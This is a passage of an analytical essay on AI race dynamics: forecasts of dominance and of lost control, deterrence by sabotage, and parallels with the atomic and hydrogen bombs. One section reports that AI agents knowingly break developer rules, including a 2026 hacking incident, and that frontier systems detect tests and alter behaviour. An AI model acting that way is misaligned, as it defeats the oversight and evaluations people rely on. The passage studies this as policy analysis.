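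Rehman and colleagues also doubt that sabotage is much of a punishment, since a state that stops voluntarily loses its AI programme too. Suppose that reaching superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, and that it loses an investment of 1 if its rival disables the project. The state gains from trying if its chance of succeeding is above 9 percent. If failure also led to a crisis that meant a further loss of 9, that chance would have to be above 50 percent. The threat of escalation therefore provides most of the deterrence.

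Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the proposal would be useful even against a determined racer. The racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its rivals could steer it away from the riskiest methods by threatening those in particular. It would also reveal its intentions if it continued despite warnings. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

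### Whether China would attack

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, tries to put numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes that the United States is ahead and breaks the prediction into three steps:

- China expects that, if the United States alone develops superintelligence, the Communist Party will lose power or China will cease to be a great power (about 70 percent likely).
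- Given that belief, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (about 60 percent).
- The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage works as a deterrent, and they imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance of a delay of at least six months. But the first two steps already include such a delay, so by these estimates the chance of one is 42 percent.

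The numbers are personal judgements, but they help show the effect of a jointly trusted forecast. If it made China certain that American superintelligence would end its power, and nothing else changed, the chance of successful deterrence would rise from 25 to 36 percent. The chance of dangerous escalation, in which an attack is followed by American defiance, would rise in the same proportion, from 17 to 24 percent.

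The other steps would probably change too. An American government that believed the forecast would have more to gain from pressing on. But if it knew that China also believed the forecast and would act on it, it might decide not to start racing. Delaney thinks a government worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to agree to a joint slowdown.

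China also has reasons not to attack. It may fear retaliation, or expect to copy American advances quickly enough that no decisive gap opens. Karl Mueller suggests in Kreps and colleagues that Beijing might be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. That strategy would favour espionage over sabotage, because sabotage would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A trusted forecast of a short, decisive race would remove that scepticism, which gives China a reason to wait.

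### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

In the earlier example, a war destroys only a fifth of what the two states value. A nuclear war would destroy far more. The table uses Powell's formula to show how much the level of destruction matters, still assuming that the two states have even odds of winning now and that the rising state would certainly win later.

| Share of value that war destroys | Declining state's payoff from fighting now | Most it can expect later | It attacks if δ is above |
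|---|---|---|---|
| 20% now and later | 0.4 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 60% now and later | 0.2 | 0.6 | Never |
| 60% now, nothing later | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |

If war stays very destructive, even a state that would certainly lose has no reason to attack, because its rival will concede a lot to avoid fighting. But if the state expects AI to let its rival win without suffering any damage, it can no longer count on those concessions, and it may accept a terrible war now while it can still retaliate.

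Thirty years after his paper on the causes of war, Fearon argues in an essay for the RAND and Perry World House volume that AGI will not bring about that last case. To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either to destroy an opponent's whole arsenal at once or to build a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and hit every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A missile defence would not stop warheads delivered by underwater drone or smuggled into a city beforehand.

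Economic dominance would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival either. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state defending its survival can outbid a stronger one. Fearon concludes that fear of a rival reaching AGI first justifies neither an intense arms race nor a preemptive attack. If both governments trusted Fearon's forecast, they would have less reason to race or to attack first.

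He also considers what follows if people refuse to set any limits on what AGI could do. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on it immediately, by force if necessary. A sufficiently extreme forecast of dominance is therefore an argument for attack rather than for racing, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

Fearon's case is stronger on complete disarmament than on the transition. He accepts that AGI could make existing nuclear forces more vulnerable for a time, and that the countermeasures would have their own costs and dangers. A state that feared losing its deterrent before it could fix the vulnerability would temporarily be in the last row of the table. Fearon thinks a planned first strike would still be unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike. Better targeting could also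 help a country seize territory that its opponent doesn't consider vital, and his example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, is more pessimistic in the same volume. He argues that a state could face overwhelming pressure to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. The superpowers had years to develop the ideas and diplomatic channels that eventually stabilised the Cold War, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months.

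### Making dominance less likely

Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, explains that war could still happen even if Fearon is right about the technology, because decisions to attack depend on what leaders believe. He recalls that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly. He therefore advises a leading state not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. Even if the US government followed that advice, it could fail to reassure rivals, because AI companies get more attention and need bold claims to attract investment.

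Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack into three groups: protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation and reassuring the rival. Mueller notes that these can conflict. For example, a state that makes its data centres hard to destroy cannot also reassure its rival by leaving them exposed. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to stay anonymous. Some measures, such as better methods for identifying who carried out a cyberattack, avoid these conflicts.

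Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume, expect leads in AI to be short and their value uncertain, so there would be less reason for dramatic action. They think a conventional arms control treaty would require inspections too intrusive for rivals to accept. Instead, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for example by giving them distinct hardware.

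In the RAND study *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand the transition to AGI, whoever leads it. They argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries, without trying to win the race or slow it.

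In terms of Powell's model, countermeasures raise the share that a state can expect to keep if its rival gets ahead. In the original example, a state that could count on a later share of 0.4 instead of 0.2 would never gain by attacking. A forecast that a rival will reach AGI first would then do less to provoke war or speed up racing, because being first would matter less.

The Rideout strategy conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. If the United States protected its data centres while China had no comparable defence against American AI, China would lose its means of stopping an American breakthrough and might attack before the protection was complete. Resilience is safer if both sides have it. Even then, the strategy would do little to restrain a race that ended in loss of control, because it does not slow AI development.

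## Whether rivals would believe both forecasts equally

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, whether rivals hold back depends on how large the danger is relative to the gain from racing. A forecast that doubles both changes neither the game nor the trust needed for restraint. If a forecast predicts both dominance and lost control, its effect therefore depends on how firmly a government believes each prediction.

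In the earlier example, the gain from racing is 16 and the danger is 20. A forecast now predicts that AI will double both, and a government weights each prediction by its confidence in that prediction.

| Belief in dominance | Belief in lost control | Gain from racing | Danger | Game | Confidence in the rival needed to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 25.6 | 32 | Coordination game | 80% |
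| 90% | 30% | 30.4 | 26 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 30% | 90% | 20.8 | 38 | Coordination game | 55% |

Restraint remains an option for a government that is certain of dominance only if it is more than 60 percent convinced of the danger. Both governments must pass this kind of test, because if only one holds the beliefs in the second row, it races whatever the other does, and the other then does best to race too.

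### Why belief in dominance might imply belief in danger

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the forecast of dominance should also accept the forecast of danger. Advocates of an American race already assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman start from these assumptions and work out what such an advantage would require.

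Military advantage is relative, so if AI brought only gradual gains, rivals could keep up by building their own systems, or see the threat coming and interfere. A decisive advantage therefore requires a very rapid jump in capability, most plausibly because AI has begun to automate AI research. The resulting system would have to overcome nuclear deterrence and beat any likely coalition of armed forces and other advanced AIs.

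Katzke and Futerman think a jump of this kind makes loss of control worse and more likely. A system that could overpower every army could also overpower the state that built it. Methods that controlled one generation of AI might fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have very little time to find new methods. A system with this much military value would probably pursue goals on its own, and its designers might specify those goals badly or train it to pursue slightly different ones. A race adds to the danger by drawing resources away from research on control.

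They see two further dangers. The first is that a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project, unless it failed to notice the project or thought it was likely to win the race itself. Better security would not solve this, because a rival that can no longer keep pace by stealing the research may turn to force. The second is that even a superintelligence under firm control would make a coup easier, by giving a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. The risk of a coup should worry a democracy more than a ruling party that expects to run the system itself, so it may not restrain both rivals equally.

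Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If a state that races alone gets 2 and one that restrains itself alone gets 0, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival will also show restraint is above about 11 percent. The threshold is so low because mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as mutual racing.

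Losing control of AI is more likely if AI improves fast enough to make one state dominant than if it does not. But this argument from dominance to danger does not show that the risk is large. A government could accept every step and raise its estimate of the risk only from 1 percent to 3 percent. Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, yet they call the probability high in their summary of the argument.

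They also give an example in which a state believes both forecasts and still races. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so going ahead is the safer choice. The United States would prefer restraint only if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10 percent, or the risk from its own system above 20 percent. Expecting a more severe loss of control would not change its choice, because it already considers defeat the worst possible outcome.

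The RAND model also includes only the danger that racing adds. If AI is bound to improve explosively once it can do its own research, even a careful developer might lose control. A government that believed this would have good reason to want a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence, but little reason to build it more slowly than a rival.

### When the advantage is slower or narrower

The link between the forecasts weakens if a leader could pull ahead through years of small gains, improving its controls along the way. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely because the losing states would foresee the result and could intervene, and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders. Neither reason is conclusive. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and a state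 that fell behind slowly might never reach a point where an attack seemed justified. Export controls could also slow the technology's spread across borders.

A decisive system might also be narrow. For example, a program that only searched sonar and satellite data for an adversary's nuclear forces would not need goals of its own. A government might reject Fearon's doubts, set out in Kreps and colleagues, that a nuclear power could be disarmed. It could then believe that such a system would bring dominance without having much reason to fear losing control of it.

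Conversely, Mateusz points out that an AI system might be able to take over or destabilise civilisation but not to reliably shift the balance of power in one country's favour.

### Why governments may believe one forecast more

Officials can watch an AI system write software or break into a network, but they have to infer the chance of losing control of a future system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that nobody can have decisive evidence about how hard it is to align AGI until sufficiently capable systems exist. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This would make them underestimate the danger of rogue AI, but it would also make preventive war less likely. As AI becomes more capable, officials will probably come to believe forecasts of its power sooner than forecasts that they could lose control of it.

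In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues described the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering as arguably the early stages of an intelligence explosion. They also cited a 2026 paper reporting that AI systems are more persuasive than human experts.

Evidence about whether AI can be controlled has also accumulated. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Their sources include an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute and August 2026 reports by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR on a hacking incident that involved AI agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident like this supports both forecasts, because a government would value agents that can hack but has reason to worry if they break their developer's rules.

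Governments may remember the first lesson longer than the second, especially if developers contain each incident before it does much harm. Rendall and colleagues think decades without nuclear war have made governments complacent, and they worry that apparent success in aligning AGI could do the same. Tests may reassure officials too easily, because frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

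Expert estimates do not settle the matter. The surveys cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* give probabilities of a bad outcome from AI ranging from about 5 to 31 percent, depending on its severity, and a government that wants to race can choose the lowest. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues rely on that review and a survey from the same year, so even their recent account uses estimates that predate the incidents of 2026.

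A government might also accept an average estimate of the danger but consider itself an exception. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a popular response, promoted especially by leading AI companies, of solving alignment first and then building only aligned systems. An official who trusts their country's programme to do this can believe that AI is dangerous in a rival's hands but manageable at home. In Tan's model of preemption, even slight confidence of this kind turns fear of catastrophe into a reason to deploy sooner.

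The forecast of dominance also has powerful promoters. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use the language of national security to resist regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the United States should beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

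Concern about losing control of AI has grown too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites the open letters of 2023, in which experts called for a pause and warned of extinction, and a poll in which about 60 percent supported a six-month pause. It concludes that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and that this makes more room for cooperation. But there is more room only if the perceived value of winning has risen more slowly. Mateusz writes that the argument for racing to world dominance became prominent in 2024, a year after the letters, so belief in the value of winning was growing as well.

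The rivals may also start from different views of the danger. In a survey reported in Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, students ranked AI lowest among possible existential threats, but 31 percent thought the government should regulate it and only 6 percent actively disagreed. In the seven countries covered by *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. A government could therefore find public support for joint safety rules even where few people expect AI to threaten human survival.

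### Forecasts that no state will dominate

Some researchers reject the forecast of dominance itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. If capability rose in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A leader would therefore need a very large lead, and they see several ways to lose it:

- Returns to computing power and data may diminish, which makes each advance harder for the leader than catching up is for its rivals.
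- Rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs, or steal the model. On a five-level security scale, where the highest level would stop the best-resourced state attackers, observers generally place AI companies at two or three.
- Military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

AI might discover more efficient ways to train its successors, or help companies prevent theft, and so let the leader extend its lead. But such a rapid gain in capability would raise the risk that nobody controls the outcome. A convincing forecast of lost control would therefore make winning look less valuable as well as more dangerous.

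In the payoff table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, mutual restraint is worth 3, mutual racing 1, and restraining alone 0. Their doubts lead them to cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, and they say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still as good as restraint against a rival that restrains, and better against one that races, so a state would have reason to restrain only if it were certain that its rival would too. If stronger doubts cut the value of racing alone to 2, a state should restrain once its rival was more than 50 percent likely to do so.

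Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues instead in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that dominance is possible in the long run but that no state can now be justifiably confident of achieving it. States do not know which research methods will succeed, how well AI will perform in combat, or what their rivals have stolen. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon, for example, spent years inside critical American infrastructure before anyone discovered it in 2023.

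This uncertainty gives rivals a reason to cooperate, and Drexler warns that removing it could be dangerous. A state that became sure it was losing might take extreme measures, such as exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude offshore to destroy the electronics in data centres without directly killing anyone. On this view, a precise and trusted forecast of who will win could do more harm than a vague one. But the benefit is specific to uncertainty about the winner. In the climate experiments, uncertainty about where the danger began made cooperation collapse, and in Baliga and Sjöström's model, uncertainty about a rival's intentions starts an arms race.

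Others expect AI to spread too slowly for one state to dominate. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Katzke and Futerman concede that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading developer would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may be focusing more on adopting AI widely, and the United States more on developing the most advanced models. If AI does spread slowly, China could gain most of the benefits through this strategy without winning the race to AGI.

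Suppose both governments came to trust a forecast that the loser would do almost as well as the winner. In the first example, this might raise the loser's payoff from 20 to 80 and cut the gain from racing from 16 to 4. If the danger stayed at 20, a state would need to be only 20 percent confident that its rival would show restraint, instead of 80 percent. But Katzke and Futerman's reasoning also applies in reverse. If AI improves too slowly for anyone to dominate, loss of control should be less likely too. If the danger fell to 5, the required confidence would return to 80 percent. Racing would do less harm in that world, and a state that was falling behind would have less reason to attack.

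The worst case may be that no state can dominate but both governments believe one will. Mateusz describes how a race for dominance that neither can achieve could end in a stand-off like the Cold War, with proxy wars that might escalate between powers armed with advanced AI.

### How people respond to each message

Researchers have tested messages about the AI race on members of the public, though the most informative experiment is now old. Zhang and Dafoe, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for the research centre GovAI. All of them read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, while each of the others read one of three short news articles:

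- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if that worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. It did not clearly raise support for cooperation. The nationalist article had little effect, perhaps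 because all respondents had already read that a race was under way.

Most people did not treat investment and cooperation as alternatives. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of only −0.05 between the two answers, and −0.12 in the group that read the Musk article. The experiment suggests that a warning can weaken support for racing, but the Hawking article contained the same warning and had no clear effect. Neither article was about losing control of AI.

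Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction engage the public less than warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health. People may avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. If officials react similarly, a forecast of losing control of AI would have to describe a concrete sequence of events to compete with a forecast of dominance.

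A small pilot study, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, surveyed 42 people from an online LessWrong group about the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China within 100 years. About half first imagined being president during a crisis in which China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly and advisers recommended an immediate military strike. Their estimates were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the other group's. For a joint pause in AI development, they gave an average of 19 percent, compared with 13 percent in the other group. Yet 38 percent of those who read the scenario authorised the strike. The sample is far too small and unusual to show how a government would react.

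Wording can affect how people answer polls about AI. America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, asked Americans about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Afterwards, 33 percent wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, which the group reports as a 14 percent increase. The poll had no comparison group, so part of the change may have come from asking the question twice. In the same poll, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. That distrust could prevent restraint even among people who accept the danger.

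Americans still want both AI leadership and safety. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. When an April 2026 poll required a choice, most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In the RAND survey, people who knew more about AI valued leadership more but were no more worried about China leading. In the seven-country study, people who knew more about AI were also more supportive of regulation. As people become more familiar with AI, they may therefore want both leadership and caution more.

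### What forecasters should publish

Forecasters have to decide whether to publish a forecast that could start an arms race. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information. Publishing a correct forecast that AI will bring dominance could create such a risk, because a government might do more damage by acting on the forecast than it would have done without it.

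In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race can do harm even if no race is taking place, by encouraging developers to neglect safety and making rivals less willing to talk. In later work that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed that it was racing to AGI. If that is right, an American forecast that assumes a Chinese race could help cause one.

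In 2021 the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky described two ways of thinking about transformative AI. The "competition" frame focuses on who will be ahead when it arrives, and the "caution" frame focuses on avoiding an outcome that is bad for everyone. He worried that people would give competition too much weight by default, because they find it more exciting to help the good side win than to help everyone avoid disaster. So a forecaster who gives equal space to AI's strategic value and its shared danger might still leave readers more convinced of its strategic value.

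Politicians and company leaders already promote the forecast that AI will bring dominance, so researchers who kept quiet would mainly be withholding corrections to it. If forecasters published only the dangers and rivals discovered that they had suppressed evidence of AI's strategic value, neither government would have much reason to trust them. A private warning to one government would not work well either, because it could not create common knowledge of the risks.

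The case for publishing is strongest when forecasters state the conditions that dominance depends on. "The first country to build superintelligence will dominate" leaves out whether that country can control the system, how large a lead it needs and whether rivals can copy its work. Including those conditions would lower the prize expected by a government that took them seriously. Following Drexler's argument, forecasters could also describe the danger in detail without ranking the rivals or naming a likely winner.

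The choice is harder for forecasters who have much stronger evidence for dominance than for loss of control. If they report the evidence for both honestly, a government could end up with beliefs like those in the second row of the first table, where restraint is not worthwhile however much the government trusts its rival.

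## What earlier forecasts of decisive weapons and shared catastrophe did

Governments had to act on forecasts of decisive weapons long before AI. In 1940 and 1941, physicists told British and American leaders that a single bomb could destroy the centre of a city. Later, scientists warned of weapons that could ruin every country, including the one that used them. Archives show fairly well what Western leaders believed and did next, but it is harder to tell how much the forecasts mattered, because war and domestic politics affected the same decisions.

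### The atomic bomb

Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made the first influential forecast. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they told the British government that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, could explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They called such a bomb "practically irresistible". They had no evidence that Germany was building one, but thought it might be because the underlying theory was public. They believed that no shelter would give protection and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with the same weapon. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so they argued that a country that waited for proof of a German bomb would start its own too late.

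The MAUD Committee (1941), a panel of British scientists, began "with more skepticism than belief" but concluded that an atomic bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. It added that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no nation would want to be caught without one. A review by the US National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated the bomb's power more cautiously but also concluded that it might determine military superiority within a few years.

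| | Uranium needed | Force, in tons of TNT | First bombs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | About 0.5 kg | 1,000 (of dynamite) | Uranium in several months at best | "Not prohibitive" |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | About 11 kg | 1,800 | End of 1943 | £5 million for the plant |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | 60 to 3,000 | Three to four years | $80 million to $130 million |
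| What happened | About 70 kg, enriched | About 15,000 at Hiroshima | August 1945 | About $2 billion |

Most of the forecasters' numbers were badly wrong, but they were right that the bomb would work and transform war. The Academy also predicted the timing well, since the bombing of Hiroshima came three years and nine months after the date on its report.

American officials were slow to believe in the atomic bomb. In May 1941 a first Academy review said that fission was unlikely to matter militarily within two years. In June the government's research committee approved $241,000 for materials, although its uranium advisers had proposed a $583,000 programme. *Piles of piles* (2020) identifies the MAUD report as the most important stimulus that summer, apart from the Academy's own reviews. The report's authors had high credibility with President Roosevelt and his science advisers, according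 to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. One adviser, James Conant, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war. But in September, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), he said that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first".

*A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, from the Department of Energy, recounts that on 9 October Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, to move as fast as possible but not to start production without permission. On 27 November, ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Bush sent Roosevelt the Academy's report. In an accompanying letter, now published by the National Security Archive, he said that he was forming an engineering group to plan for production.

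The war is the main rival explanation for what followed. Before Pearl Harbor, the government had signed about $300,000 in research contracts. A year later, Bush (1942), in *Present Status and Future Program*, asked for at least $315 million, about a thousand times as much. The forecast explains why the United States began pursuing the bomb while it was still at peace, but the scale of the project was due in large part to the war.

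Fear of a German bomb outlasted the evidence for one. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, report that Peierls studied German physics journals early in the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, noticed a German paper suggesting that its authors were far behind, but warned that it might be a deception. By then the Manhattan Project had too much momentum to stop. In April 1945, with Germany close to defeat, the project's commander gave another reason to continue, writing that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*).

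Reassuring the Allies directly would probably not have helped. Heisenberg, the leading figure in Germany's uranium research, later said that he had tried to let Allied scientists know that Germany was not building a bomb. The review *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* argues that the Allies would probably have dismissed such a message as disinformation, and that it would only have encouraged them.

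### Germany's forecast that a bomb would come too late

By 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that an atomic bomb was possible in principle but would take many years. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), he thought it was beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' means too.

The German army acted on this kind of estimate. In December 1941, with its advance on Moscow stalling, its head of research told the institutes working on uranium that the army could justify the work only if a practical use was certain in the foreseeable future. The army soon cut funding for the work and handed control to a civilian council. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not make a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer paid for a bunker to house a reactor, but backed the V-2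 rocket instead. The rocket programme cost 2 billion marks, about 200 times the estimated budget for all of Germany's wartime nuclear research.

In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), the historian Mark Walker describes how German scientists promoted their research by telling officials that an atomic bomb would be immensely powerful and warning that the Americans, who had far more resources, were apparently working on one. The officials still did not race to build it because they did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. The expected date of a decisive weapon can therefore matter as much as its power.

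Popp and colleagues disagree with Walker about how seriously the scientists tried. They argue that Germany never had a forecast good enough to accept or reject, because nobody there did what Frisch and Peierls had done in a few days and worked out how a bomb would function. Heisenberg's account of a nuclear explosive took up half a page of a 42-page report on reactors. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany would have had a small chance of building a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a large project by mid-1940.

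Resources could also explain the difference between the two countries. The American economy was more than twice the size of Germany's, and Allied bombers were attacking German laboratories.

### The Soviet programme before and after Hiroshima

Soviet spies obtained the MAUD Committee's findings in the autumn of 1941. The Soviet Union therefore had much the same forecast as the United States, but it reacted far more slowly. German armies were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the intelligence was a trick. Stalin's government ordered scientists to resume uranium research in September 1942 and set up a small laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov the next year.

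Hiroshima led the Soviet Union to expand its atomic bomb project. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the attack, Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee with priority over most of the economy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely.

A demonstration seems to have persuaded Stalin where a forecast had not. But Germany had also surrendered by then, which freed people and materials, and stolen American designs made the work less uncertain. Walker traces the American bomb to reports of German research, and the Soviet bomb to the American one. The mistaken belief in 1941 that there was a race with Germany thus helped to start a real one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

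The commitment problem gave the United States a motive to attack the Soviet programme while it still had a nuclear monopoly, but it did not attack. Its leaders expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, and they had few bombs in the late 1940s.

### The control talks of 1946

After Hiroshima, the American and Soviet governments both knew how valuable the bomb was, and each knew that the other knew it. In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international agency own and run every dangerous nuclear facility, from mines to fuel plants. Under his plan, no state could have vetoed the punishment of violators, and the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to outlaw the weapons first, without the inspections the Americans wanted.

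Gordon Arneson, who worked for the American delegation, described the talks in an interview for the Truman Library. In July 1946 Andrei Gromyko rejected the plan as a whole and in its parts, and the Soviet position did not change in the two years Arneson was there. Arneson blamed Baruch for being arrogant and for insisting on the veto clause, but he didn't think better diplomacy would have saved the talks. He thought the Soviet Union would never have accepted anything that opened its territory. He recalled that Nikita Khrushchev later gave a similar reason for rejecting disarmament, saying that inspection would have revealed how weak the country was.

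Arneson was not a neutral witness, and he admitted that the United States would also have found the plan difficult to live with. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb and had little reason to freeze an American advantage. Even so, the episode shows that inspections can reassure the stronger side while also revealing exactly how vulnerable its rival is, a drawback that simple models of verification leave out.

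### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 led American officials to consider a far more powerful weapon, the "Super". The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. Aircraft could deliver a version hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and there was no upper limit to the size of the explosion.

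Both sides of the argument that followed accepted much the same forecast. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, five commissioners agreed on a list of technical premises:

- The weapon would probably work, and would take at least three years to develop.
- The Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time.
- As few as ten explosions might contaminate the atmosphere to a dangerous extent.
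- The United States would be able to detect the first Soviet test.
- By 1956 the weapon might not greatly increase the area that the United States could destroy in retaliation.

Three of them then advised Truman not to develop the weapon at that time. The other two wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls, and to develop the weapon if that failed and the military agreed. Officials in the same government could therefore trust the same forecast and reach opposite conclusions.

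Six members of the General Advisory Committee recommended that the United States never build the hydrogen bomb. They thought its dangers to humanity far outweighed any military advantage, and that an American project would not deter a Soviet one. They also thought America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb. Two other members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting all nations to pledge not to develop it. They argued that this could work without inspectors because other countries would probably detect a test from a distance.

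Gordon Dean, one of the dissenting commissioners, replied that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. Like David Tan's model of preemption, this argument treats the rival's effort as given.

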